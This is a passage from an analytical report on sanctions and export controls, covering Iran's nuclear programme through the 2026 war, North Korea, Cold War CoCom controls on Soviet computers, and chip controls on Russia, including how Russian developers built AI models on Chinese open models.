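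The most easily overlooked explanation for the agreement is that the United States changed its demands. The Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, and for years the United States insisted that Iran should have no enrichment at all. Iran never agreed to this, whatever the pressure. In the Oman talks, American negotiators indicated that they could accept a limited enrichment programme, and the interim agreement of November 2013 specified that a final settlement would include one. This fits the finding by Hufbauer and colleagues that sanctions with modest goals succeeded much more often than those with ambitious ones.

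The concession casts some doubt on how much the sanctions achieved. In 2005, before any UN sanctions, Iran offered Britain, France and Germany a plan that began with about 3,000 centrifuges under inspection, and they turned it down. Ten years later, after great economic damage, the same governments accepted 5,060 centrifuges. However, the 2005 offer would have let Iran expand towards industrial production, while the JCPOA imposed a small stockpile, a long freeze and much closer inspection. Sanctions probably helped to win those stricter terms. They did not win an end to enrichment, and if the United States had kept demanding that, Iran might well have rejected the stricter terms too.

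## Iran after 2018 and North Korea: heavy pressure without a settlement

The nuclear agreement with Iran operated in full for little more than two years. In May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it and began a campaign of "maximum pressure", which restored all the earlier American sanctions and added new ones. Iran lost most of its oil exports and later regained them. It also built up a stock of uranium enriched much closer to weapons grade than any it had held before 2015. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and went to war with it again in 2026, and there is still no settlement. North Korea completed a nuclear arsenal under even tighter sanctions. Both cases bear on AI because a government could come to see frontier AI the way these two see their nuclear programmes, as something it can't safely do without.

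### Maximum pressure

The new campaign had much broader aims than the old one. Before 2015, according to Kilcrease, economic pressure was meant only to keep Iran from building a nuclear weapon. In May 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo listed twelve demands, including an end to all enrichment, an end to support for armed groups across the Middle East and a withdrawal from Syria.

Few governments joined the American sanctions. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had repeatedly found Iran within the agreement's limits, and European governments wanted to save it. The EU forbade its companies to comply with the sanctions, but those companies had more to lose in the American market than in the Iranian one. Britain, France and Germany founded a company called INSTEX to settle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, for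 medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

The United States did great damage to Iran's economy almost alone. In November 2018 it let eight buyers keep importing reduced amounts of Iranian oil, but it ended those exceptions in May 2019. By most estimates, Iran's exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in early 2018 to less than 500,000 in 2020, which was less than half the lowest level during the earlier campaign. The economy shrank in 2018 and 2019.

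Iran waited a year for the Europeans to make up its losses, then began to exceed the limits in steps. In July 2019 it passed the caps on its stockpile and enrichment level. It enriched uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April, days after an explosion damaged the plant at Natanz. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of uranium at 60 per cent.

This material is nearly finished. On the assumptions used earlier for the JCPOA, a bomb needs about 40 kg of it and only 67 separative work units (SWU), instead of 4,800 from natural uranium. A single cascade of 170 advanced centrifuges, each delivering 4 SWU a year, could do that work in about five weeks:

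67 ÷ (170 × 4) ≈ 0.10 years

At 40 kg per bomb, the whole stockpile would be enough for 11 bombs, though Iran would still have to build them. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) also gives 11 as the maximum.

Defenders of maximum pressure fairly point out that Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent only after Trump had left office, when its oil exports were recovering. Their argument that the JCPOA's limits were temporary anyway is weaker, because the caps on enrichment and on the stockpile ran until 2031. Only the limits on centrifuges would have begun to lapse by now.

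### The strikes of June 2025 and snapback

The United States and Iran were negotiating a new agreement in June 2025 when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites. The United States joined the attack on 22 June and bombed three nuclear sites. Kilcrease writes that it did so in response to Iran's rejection of a proposal to stop all enrichment on Iranian soil, the same demand Iran had refused for years before 2013. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites.

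Britain, France and Germany now turned to snapback, the procedure for restoring the old UN sanctions. Washington had tried to use it in 2020, but nearly every other member of the Security Council said the United States had lost the right when it left the agreement. The three European states had stayed in, and on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the procedure expired, they notified the Council that Iran was in serious breach. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran did not satisfy them, and the sanctions came back on 27 September.

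The snapback procedure worked as intended, since neither Russia nor China could veto the sanctions' return. But both governments called the move invalid and refused to apply the restored sanctions. American secondary sanctions already threatened anyone who bought Iranian oil, so the UN measures did little more to deter buyers who had decided to ignore that threat. According to Kilcrease, Iran was exporting more than 2 million barrels a day at the end of 2025, about three months after snapback.

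### The war of 2026 and the missing uranium

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, this time across the whole country, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for Gulf oil. As energy prices rose sharply, Washington eased some of its sanctions on Iran and on certain Russian energy sales to get more oil to market.

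In mid-June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war. After Iran promised open passage through the strait and the return of inspectors, the Treasury then licensed sales of Iranian oil for 60 days, according to Xinhua's *U.S. issues temporary license for Iranian oil sales* (2026). The IAEA's director-general, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). But talks in Doha ended on 1 July without progress on nuclear issues, and the arrangement collapsed within days. On 7 July, hours after projectiles hit three tankers in the strait, the United States revoked the oil licence (AP, *US Revokes License that Authorized Sale of Iranian Oil*, 2026).

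Negotiators kept discussing a smaller deal. In September they explored a phased agreement in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its blockade, according to The Straits Times' *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz* (2026). In early November Iranian officials were reportedly studying concrete nuclear proposals. Trump then told Vice President JD Vance, who had been involved in the talks, to focus on domestic matters. On 1 December Trump said the United States no longer wanted an agreement, according to Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026). The naval blockade was still in place, and the Iranian military was reporting new tanker explosions in the strait, according to CGTN's *Trump says US no longer seeking Iran agreement as Middle East tensions persist* (2026).

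Iran's highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for. Most of it is probably in tunnels at Isfahan, where the IAEA has observed regular vehicle traffic around an entrance. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors visited only the undamaged power reactor at Bushehr in the quarter before the agency's November board meeting. The United States and its European allies told the board that the agency had lost track of the stockpile a year and a half earlier.

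Inspectors have also never seen one of Iran's enrichment plants. Iran declared it to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency's admission that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the same tunnel network. The plant may be damaged or empty, but one or two working cascades would be enough to turn the 60 per cent uranium into weapons material within months. That is why the IAEA wants to find both the plant and the uranium.

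### Relief that can be revoked

A government that accepts limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief makes a concession now for years of future trade. The offer is worth less if the other side can cancel that trade at will. Kilcrease explains that the United States provided much of the JCPOA's relief through presidential waivers, while the laws behind the sanctions remained in place. A new president could therefore restore the sanctions without asking Congress.

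Long-term investments suffered most. The French company Total agreed in 2017 to help develop a huge Iranian gas field and pulled out the next year. When Washington cancelled the licences, Airbus had delivered three of the about 100 aircraft Iran Air had ordered. Each later offer of sanctions relief was shorter than the one before.

| Relief | What it allowed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| JCPOA, from January 2016 | Oil sales, banking and foreign investment | Less than three years |
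| Exceptions for eight buyers, from November 2018 | Reduced purchases of oil | Six months |
| Treasury licence, from 21 June 2026 | Production and sale of oil, with payment in dollars | 16 of the promised 60 days |

A buyer needs weeks to arrange, load and ship a cargo, so a 60-day licence covers one or two voyages and gives refineries and banks no reason to rebuild their business with Iran. On 30 June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Iran had found no customers except China because other buyers feared the consequences, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*Bessent Says Iran Oil Sales Still Limited Despite US Waiver*, 2026). The licence had been in force for only nine days, which is a short trial, but the buyers were right to be cautious. A week after Bessent spoke, the Treasury banned new purchases and allowed ten days to finish existing deals, Gökkoyun (2026) reported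 for Turkey's Anadolu agency in *ABD, İran petrolünün satışına geçici olarak izin veren lisansı iptal etti*.

Sanctioning states need some power to revoke relief, because otherwise the target could collect the money and cheat. But revoking relief from a target that has complied damages their credibility. Iran was within the JCPOA's limits in 2018, so its leaders learned that compliance had not protected them. The July 2026 revocation at least followed attacks on shipping that Iran had promised to leave alone.

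The broken agreement changed what Iran asks for. In talks with the Biden administration in 2021 and 2022, it wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave a restored JCPOA, which no president could give. In 2026 it insisted for months on sanctions relief and the release of frozen assets before any nuclear talks. It also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. In 2015 it shipped most of its low-enriched stock to Russia. Iran could not easily take back such a shipment, while Washington can restore sanctions quickly, so Iran has good reason to keep the material until it receives sanctions relief.

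### The customers who stayed, and the trade they built

In 2012 China reduced its purchases of Iranian oil and did not buy what other countries gave up. After 2018 it saw less reason to help, because the United States had abandoned an agreement that China had signed and Iran was selling at a discount. India, Japan and South Korea stopped buying, and by most estimates China became the destination for about nine-tenths of Iran's oil exports.

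Many of the buyers are small private refineries that do little business in dollars, so they have less to fear from secondary sanctions than a large bank does. The Treasury blacklisted several of them in 2025. A serious attempt to stop the trade would mean threatening major Chinese banks or ports, and no administration has been willing to risk the consequences for the American economy. One large customer outside the coalition can keep the target solvent, and Kilcrease concludes that a campaign needs the cooperation of whichever countries control the trade, including adversaries.

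That customer also gives smugglers a steady market, which lets them improve their methods. Old tankers with obscure owners carry Iranian oil, switch off their tracking signals and transfer their cargo to other ships at sea. Much of the oil reaches China labelled as Malaysian, and China's customs have recorded far more oil from Malaysia than Malaysia produces. Small Chinese banks with few Western connections handle payments in renminbi. Such a network is expensive to set up but fairly cheap to run, and it can spread to other sanctioned countries. After 2022, Russia copied Iran's methods when it assembled its own "shadow fleet", so the same shipowners and brokers could serve two large clients.

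Evading sanctions still costs Iran money, but it brings in enough for the country to get by. Brent crude sold for a little over $60 a barrel at the end of 2025. If Iran received $55 a barrel, 2 million barrels a day earned it about $40 billion a year, compared with about $50 billion a year on roughly 1.25 million barrels a day at 2012 prices.

### North Korea

North Korea took evasion further. The sanctions against it began with one of the most effective financial measures the United States has ever used. In September 2005 the Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, a "primary money laundering concern". The designation froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. Banks across Asia then closed other North Korean accounts, often without any legal duty to do so, because they feared losing access to the American financial system. Kilcrease considers these closures far more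 damaging than the freeze. American officials later applied the same method to Iran.

North Korea demanded the money back before it would negotiate further. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, while the funds were still frozen. The next year the United States agreed to release them, but commercial banks were so afraid to handle the money that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had to help move it through Russia. North Korea then shut down its main reactor at Yongbyon. The pressure had won a concession, but it lasted only until 2009, when North Korea resumed work there.

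UN sanctions followed each major advance in North Korea's weapons programmes. The early resolutions restricted weapons and technology, and later ones targeted income from coal, textiles, seafood and workers abroad. By 2017 they covered the large majority of the country's trade. China enforced them seriously for a while, and its recorded imports from North Korea fell by almost 90 per cent in 2018. The economic harm probably explains why Kim Jong Un asked Trump to lift the most damaging UN sanctions when they met in Hanoi in February 2019. In return, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon. Trump wanted much more, and the summit ended without a deal.

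By then North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests and flown a missile with enough range to reach the American mainland. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the country had assembled about 50 warheads. North Korea has largely refused to discuss giving them up since the Hanoi summit.

China and Russia voted for the UN sanctions on North Korea, but at first enforced them weakly and later obstructed them. China fears that a collapse in North Korea would spill across their shared border. Russia wants North Korean support for its war in Ukraine and has offered banking services in return. In 2022 the two vetoed further sanctions, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the existing ones. Those sanctions remain in force because the United States could veto any resolution to lift them, though China or Russia could also block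 any attempt to strengthen them.

North Korea also found a way to raise money without customers. In February 2025 its Lazarus Group of hackers stole $1.5 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, 60 times the sum frozen at Banco Delta Asia and several times North Korea's official annual exports. The thieves lose some of the value when they convert it into usable money, but the transfer requires no correspondent bank that the Treasury could threaten. The methods that worked in 2005 therefore cannot prevent it.

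### Why governments hold out

Kilcrease argues that North Korea's rulers see their arsenal as the guarantee of their own survival, so that the American demand for complete denuclearisation asks them to give up the very thing they think keeps them alive. A simple inequality shows how much this matters. Rulers will trade away a programme only if:

p × s × C > V

Here C is the economic cost of the sanctions, s is the share of that cost that the rulers feel, p is the chance that relief will last, and V is the programme's value to them. Suppose sanctions cost a country 10 per cent of its income, its rulers feel 30 per cent of the loss, and they see a 50 per cent chance that relief will last. The sanctions then weigh on them as much as a 1.5 per cent loss of income, which is very small compared with the risk of being overthrown or killed.

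Evasion lowers C. Repression lowers s, because people who can't vote or protest have few ways to make their hardship a problem for the government. Kilcrease contrasts North Korea with Iran before 2015, where a somewhat more open political system let middle-class discontent reach the leadership. Broken agreements lower p. V rises whenever a government without nuclear weapons comes under attack. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003 and died in 2011 during an uprising that NATO aircraft supported. Iran had no bomb when the United States and Israel struck it, and the strikes may have strengthened North Korea's belief that its own weapons protect it.

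In 2020 Kim Jong Un closed North Korea's borders to keep out covid-19, which came close to testing whether heavier economic pressure would make the country disarm. Recorded trade with China fell by about four-fifths in a single year, a deeper cut than sanctions had achieved. The weapons programme continued, and in 2022 North Korea launched more missiles than in any earlier year. Since the leadership was willing to impose this hardship to keep out a virus, it is unlikely to disarm to avoid similar hardship from sanctions.

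The inequality also suggests why Iran accepted the more modest American demands of 2015. Iran could later rebuild an enrichment programme that it had only shrunk, so V was much lower than it would have been for giving up enrichment. Bearable pain from sanctions and a reasonable hope of relief were therefore enough.

### Did the strikes replace sanctions or reinforce them?

Trump concludes that economic pressure was never going to be enough. In November 2026 he defended the bombing, saying that "long term, it's the only answer", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The history since 2018 partly supports him. Seven years of sanctions had not stopped Iran from enriching uranium, and the strikes of June 2025 wrecked its known plants in less than two weeks.

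His critics can point out that Iran kept enrichment below 4 per cent under inspection while the JCPOA was in force, and built up the dangerous stockpile only after the United States had left. On this view, maximum pressure failed because the United States demanded concessions Iran would not make and offered relief Iran could not trust, so the failure is weak evidence about how sanctions tied to an achievable bargain would work. The Arms Control Association also stresses that the war did not destroy the nuclear programme, since Iran still has the material.

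Others think force and sanctions work best together, and most of the successes against antagonists that Hufbauer and colleagues counted involved force or the threat of it. Bombing could also make export restrictions more useful, because Iran now has to replace thousands of centrifuges and once struggled to obtain the special steel and carbon fibre for them. The restrictions might stretch a delay of months into years, but with inspectors shut out, nobody can tell whether this is happening.

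The argument for combining the two is stronger for threats than for attacks. A threat gives the target a reason to concede, because conceding prevents the strike. In June 2025 the strikes came during negotiations and, according to Kilcrease, scuttled them. Iran then had less reason to believe that talking would keep it safe and more reason to want a bomb. The attacks delayed Iran's nuclear program, but they also left the IAEA unable to monitor the uranium, which had been one of the main gains of the 2015 agreement.

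The 2026 war undermined the sanctions on Iran. The earlier oil embargo had depended on Saudi Arabia and others to replace Iranian oil, but the war blocked their exports too. The United States then relaxed sanctions on Iranian oil to lower the price, even while it was bombing Iran. Vance blamed the war for his party's defeat in the November midterm elections. The Arms Control Association expects that political damage to discourage Trump from escalating again, which also makes the threat of another attack less useful in any future negotiation.

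## Computers and chips denied to Moscow, from 1949 to today

Western governments spent 45 years trying to keep advanced technology, including computers, from the Soviet Union. Unlike the sanctions on Iran and North Korea, which aimed largely to change those governments' minds, these controls were mostly meant to deny Moscow the technology, because nobody expected the Soviet leadership to disarm in exchange for better computers. The Cold War controls are the closest historical precedent for today's chip controls. Since February 2022, Russia has faced a second, much broader set of controls.

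### How CoCom worked

The United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree on what to withhold. It began work in January 1950 and had 17 members when it closed in 1994: all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. CoCom was not based on a treaty. It probably rested on an unwritten "gentlemen's agreement", according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979). Members kept its proceedings secret, partly because a public debate might have forced some of them to leave.

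CoCom kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Members argued mainly about the industrial list, which included computers and other "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military applications. The number of embargoed items rose from 86 in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 118 by July 1958 and was about 150 in the 1970s.

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed an exception:

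1. The company applied to its own government.
2. If that government agreed, it sent the request to Paris, where members met every week.
3. The other governments examined the product, the buyer and the intended use.
4. If nobody objected, the sale could go ahead. A single objection blocked it.

Every CoCom member could veto requests for exceptions to the embargo, but the United States was almost the only one that did. CoCom considered 1,087 requests in 1977 and rejected 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. The value of approved exceptions grew from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, mostly for computers. Although the United States wanted the strictest embargo, it submitted nearly half of the requests, because American companies made the best computers.

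Once CoCom's members had refused a sale, none of them was supposed to make the same sale itself, under what the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) calls a "no undercut" rule. The rule mattered because a veto achieves little if a competitor takes the rejected order. It did not protect refusals that Washington made alone. In July 1978, President Carter stopped the American company Sperry-Univac from selling a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. A French company won the contract, and Carter reversed his decision in April 1979.

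CoCom had no inspectors and no penalties, so each government policed its own companies, some with much less effort than others. According to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, American firms that were unsure of the rules tended to refuse an order or ask for permission, while foreign firms were more likely to ship the goods. Washington's early leverage over its allies came from aid. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while the region's trade with Eastern Europe was only about $1.8 billion. The United States threatened by law to end aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods, but it never did so, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

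### Copying IBM

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to base its main line of computers on an American design, IBM's System/360. The 360 was a family of machines of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet computers generally could not share software, so users had to write much of their own. One of the most common models, the Minsk-32, averaged only 20 hours between failures.

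The CIA study *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) explains why the Soviets wanted to copy IBM's System/360. They expected a proven design to save years of development, and compatible machines could use IBM's large library of programs. Some Soviet specialists strongly opposed the plan because they found it degrading. According to the CIA, Moscow apparently made its final decision in 1969, when five East European countries joined the project. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) describes the resulting Ryad ("series") family as effectively a reverse engineering of the 360.

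The Soviet Union had difficulty producing Ryad computers in quantity. Its engineers may have had embargoed IBM machines to take apart, which would have helped them build a prototype but not mass-produce it. Ryad needed integrated circuits, multilayer circuit boards and magnetic disks, and Soviet industry was not mass-producing any of these when the project began. Moscow planned to start series production in 1970 and apparently hoped to build 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975. In 1973 the programme was at least three years late, and the Office of Economic Research expected a few hundred machines in 1975. A senior Soviet computer scientist estimated the development cost at 10 billion roubles, or $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate, compared with the about $5 billion IBM had spent on the original.

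The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) measured the resulting lag. Its analysts matched each Soviet civilian product with an American one that did the same job and compared the dates of first delivery. The comparison was quite precise because so many Soviet products were copies.

| Technology | American lead in years |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3–5 |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 |
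| Ryad mainframes | 7–8 |
| Magnetic disks | about 10 |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 |

Comparing delivery dates understates the Soviet lag, because one early machine counts as much as a thousand reliable ones. The CIA thought that allowing for quantity, quality and cost would add about four years to the mainframe lag. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between 100 and 1,000 times smaller. Low output also slowed improvement, because chipmakers find the causes of defects by making very large numbers of chips.

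Both generations of Ryad computers arrived seven to eight years after the IBM machines they copied. Copying meant a lag at least as long as it took to study each IBM product and set up production. The Soviet Union had accepted this permanent lag in exchange for a less risky design, and its slow factories made the lag long.

### Embargo or Soviet system?

The CIA gave nine main reasons for the Soviet lag, and the Western embargo was not among them. Central planners could not react quickly when a design changed. Managers cared more about production quotas than quality and gained little by taking risks. Secrecy kept engineers from learning about one another's work, and officials feared that widespread computers would weaken their control of information.

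One Japanese sale supports this view. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, a rugged type of computer memory suitable for missiles. At its rated capacity, the plant would have produced 180 million bits in its first 18 months, but it produced fewer than 8 million, less than 5 per cent. According to the CIA's information, the cause was poor Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. The Soviet Union had bought the whole technology legally but could not use it properly. The Japanese company itself stopped making this kind of memory in 1976.

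Defenders of the embargo also cited figures. Maurice Mountain, who directed export controls at the Pentagon, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years in the mid-1980s. If theft and purchases cut the lead by six years, a tighter embargo might have preserved some of it. But both estimates came from officials who wanted strong controls, and they are hard to reconcile, because the later calculation implies a much longer lead in 1978 than Mountain's two to five years.

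In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for controls on China, Lind and Mastanduno review this evidence and conclude that the Soviet economy did more than CoCom to hold back Soviet technology. They also cite Philip Hanson, a leading authority on the subject, who judged that the embargo "probably" was an important constraint on Soviet military power.

No one can say exactly how much each of the two causes contributed to the lag, because each made the other worse. A company in a market economy can look for another supplier when it loses one, but a Soviet plant had few alternatives at home, so a missing Western machine could hold up a whole production line. The same embargo would therefore do less damage to a country whose companies are good at absorbing foreign technology, which is how Lind and Mastanduno describe China.

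Much Western technology also reached the Soviet Union despite the embargo. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, set up a department in 1963 to acquire Western technology, and by the early 1980s about 1,000 of its agents were working on this. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that intelligence operations had supplied about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The CIA believed in 1985 that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its top military and civilian projects, while ordinary users faced shortages and delays. Like Iran with its centrifuges, Moscow could supply its priority projects despite the restrictions.

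### Know-how before products

By the mid-1970s some American officials thought they were controlling the wrong things. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), known as the Bucy report after its chairman, the Texas Instruments executive J. Fred Bucy, advised the Pentagon to concentrate on design and manufacturing know-how. A country that buys a product gets the use of it, but a country that learns to make the product can go on to develop better ones. A government also can't take know-how back once it has let it go. The report proposed strict control of three kinds of export:

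- **Design and manufacturing instructions**, especially when the seller also teaches the buyer, as in the sale of a complete factory.
- **"Keystone" equipment**, meaning a specialised machine that completes a production line made up of otherwise ordinary machines.
- **Products that come with detailed training** in how to operate, apply or maintain them.

Companies could export other products freely unless the products had direct military significance, so that officials would have fewer applications to check. The report also advised the Pentagon not to rely on a buyer's promise to use manufacturing equipment only for civilian work. Companies like Bucy's had a commercial interest in this advice, since it would let them sell more finished chips without training new competitors.

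In practice, the advice helped expand the controls. Lind and Mastanduno describe how the Pentagon drew up a list of critical technologies in 15 broad fields, and much of the know-how in those fields also served civilian industry.

The advice also fits some computers badly. A developer who buys an AI chip wants its computing power and does not need to know how to make it. Controls on know-how alone would still let that developer buy all the chips it needed, although they could stop a country from making its own.

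### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the quiet submarines

In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that CoCom's rules prohibited. Kongsberg, a company owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the electronic controllers. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, where they could cut large propeller blades precisely enough to make them quieter under water. American investigators linked the sale to Soviet submarines in 1987, after analysts had noticed the submarines' advanced propellers. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, so it is uncertain how much difference the sale made.

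These were keystone machines in Bucy's sense, and companies in CoCom countries dominated their production. The embargo failed anyway because the Japanese authorities relied on what the exporter told them, and Toshiba Machine had described the equipment as a simpler model. According to Lind and Mastanduno, the company had turned down earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. The French government defended those sales by saying the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits.

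The scandal led CoCom to take enforcement more seriously. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) reports that a working group began drafting common standards for licensing and enforcement in January 1988. Members promised to meet them in full by April 1991, eight months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

### The pipeline embargo

The Toshiba sale broke rules that Japan and Norway accepted, but in 1982 Washington tried to enforce a rule that its allies rejected outright. European companies were supplying equipment for a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and the Reagan administration feared that the pipeline would give Moscow money and influence. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), some in Washington wanted to halt or delay the pipeline, while others thought it inevitable and wanted to make Europe less vulnerable to a cut in supply.

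After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from selling energy equipment to the Soviet Union. European manufacturers could still supply turbines based on American technology. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American technology under licence, even if they had already signed contracts. The measure worked much like today's foreign direct product rule.

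Britain, France, West Germany and Italy refused to comply, and European governments told their companies to deliver. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest allies, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." A former American diplomat recalled in an oral history published by ADST that Reagan had approved the extension only after a "huge and bloody" argument inside the administration. The extension lasted less than five months. On 12 November Reagan (1982) told Thatcher and other leaders in *Reagan letter to Thatcher* that he was lifting the sanctions. The pipeline was complete two years later, according to Asia Business Daily's *Russian Gas Pipeline Could Pose Danger to Europe*.

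The allies had agreed to withhold military technology, but they saw the pipeline as ordinary trade. They also resented that Washington expected European companies to give up their contracts, even though Reagan had lifted an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union a year earlier, allowing American farmers to keep selling there.

The foreign direct product rule has met less open defiance, partly because the foreign companies depend more on American suppliers. A turbine maker could finish a contract with parts and drawings it already had, but a modern chip factory needs a steady supply of American spare parts, software and servicing. It could not run for long without them, even if its own government ordered it to ignore Washington.

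### Russia after February 2022

CoCom closed in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is a much looser body in which members exchange information and decide for themselves what to sell. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006) notes that one member may approve a sale that another has refused, as long as it reports the most sensitive cases. Because Russia is a member, the United States and its allies had to organise their controls outside the arrangement after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

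More than 35 governments, including those of the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, restricted sales of chips and computers to Russia. The United States applied its foreign direct product rule to the whole country. TSMC stopped making processors for Russian designers, including the Elbrus line. Russian factories could not make replacements because their best production lines were roughly two decades behind TSMC's.

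Russia's chip supplies collapsed and then recovered. In June 2022 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that exports of semiconductors to Russia had fallen by 90 per cent. But the Kyiv School of Economics, which analyses Russian customs records, found that Russia imported $2.5 billion of chips in the whole of 2022, up from $1.8 billion in 2021. Traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia had begun buying chips and sending them on to Russia. Nikkei found from Russian customs records that about three-quarters of the shipments of American chips in 2022 came from mainland China or Hong Kong. According to American officials, China supplied about 90 per cent of Russia's microelectronics imports in 2023.

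Most of these chips are easy to resell. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, and Reuters identified 450 foreign components in 27 Russian weapons and military systems, most of them from American companies. Many were ordinary parts that distributors sell by the thousand for household appliances and industrial machines. A missile needs relatively few chips, which fit in a suitcase. Lind and Mastanduno cite American officials who say that Russian and Chinese buyers can set up a shell company in days, while investigators may need years to expose it.

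The import figures overstate the recovery because prices also rose. If Russia paid 39 per cent more per chip in 2022, its extra spending bought no additional chips at all:

2.5 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 1.39

Economists at the Bank of Finland later found that the prices of export-controlled goods that China sold to Russia rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for similar goods sold to other countries. After an 87 per cent rise, a fixed budget buys little more than half as much. The controls thus worked rather like a heavy tax, which a government at war will pay for missile parts, though it then has less money for other things.

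In December 2023 the United States made the trade harder by threatening secondary sanctions against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Many Chinese banks began to delay or refuse Russian payments, and shipments of the most sensitive goods from Hong Kong fell by more than a quarter in early 2024. The trade continued through smaller banks and intermediaries, as the trade in Iranian oil had.

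### AI chips and borrowed models

AI chips are harder to smuggle in useful quantities, because a large training run needs tens of thousands of them, along with servers and networking equipment. In 2023 the head of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, said the hardest hardware to replace was graphics processors, the chips most AI developers use. Russian companies had bought some before the war. The largest supercomputer of Yandex, Russia's main search company, has about 1,600 Nvidia A100s, a chip from 2020.

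Russia has obtained newer ones since. Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, exported 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia between April and August 2024, for $300 million. That is about $270,000 per server, which was not far from the ordinary market price. With eight processors in each, the shipment contained nearly 8,900 advanced AI chips. If all of them were H100s and one developer ran them together for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, they would deliver:

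8,888 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is enough to train a capable model, but only about a twenty-eighth of the chips in the 100,000-chip run described earlier. It is also less than 0.05 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in May 2026. Russia may have other, unreported chips. But to match a leading American developer, it would need dozens of shipments of this size, and each would add to the risk of discovery.

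Russian AI developers have saved computing power by building on foreign work. In February 2025 Yandex said that it had used a Qwen model as the starting point for training YandexGPT 5 Pro. The Chinese company Alibaba publishes the Qwen models for anyone to download, and the Russian bank T-Bank has also built models on them. Sberbank says that it trained GigaChat 3 Ultra, released in November 2025, from scratch, although the design closely resembles that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. None of these systems has put Russia among the leaders in AI. A 2024 index by the British company Tortoise Media ranked the country 31st out of 83 for AI investment, innovation and use.

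Copying a published model is much quicker than copying a mainframe. Soviet engineers took seven to eight years to copy IBM's design because they had to build an industry to produce it. Yandex could download a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba in hours and adapt it with far less computing power than Alibaba had used to train it. Chip controls have little effect on that transfer, but they limit how much further a Russian company can train the model and how many people can use it.

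A country that copies technology still depends on others to develop it first and publish it. Chip controls have probably helped to keep Russia from leading AI research, although it was a minor player before 2022 and many of its programmers left after it invaded Ukraine. The controls can't stop Russia from gaining an AI ability once a company elsewhere has released a model that has it.

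## Chipmaking machines denied to China

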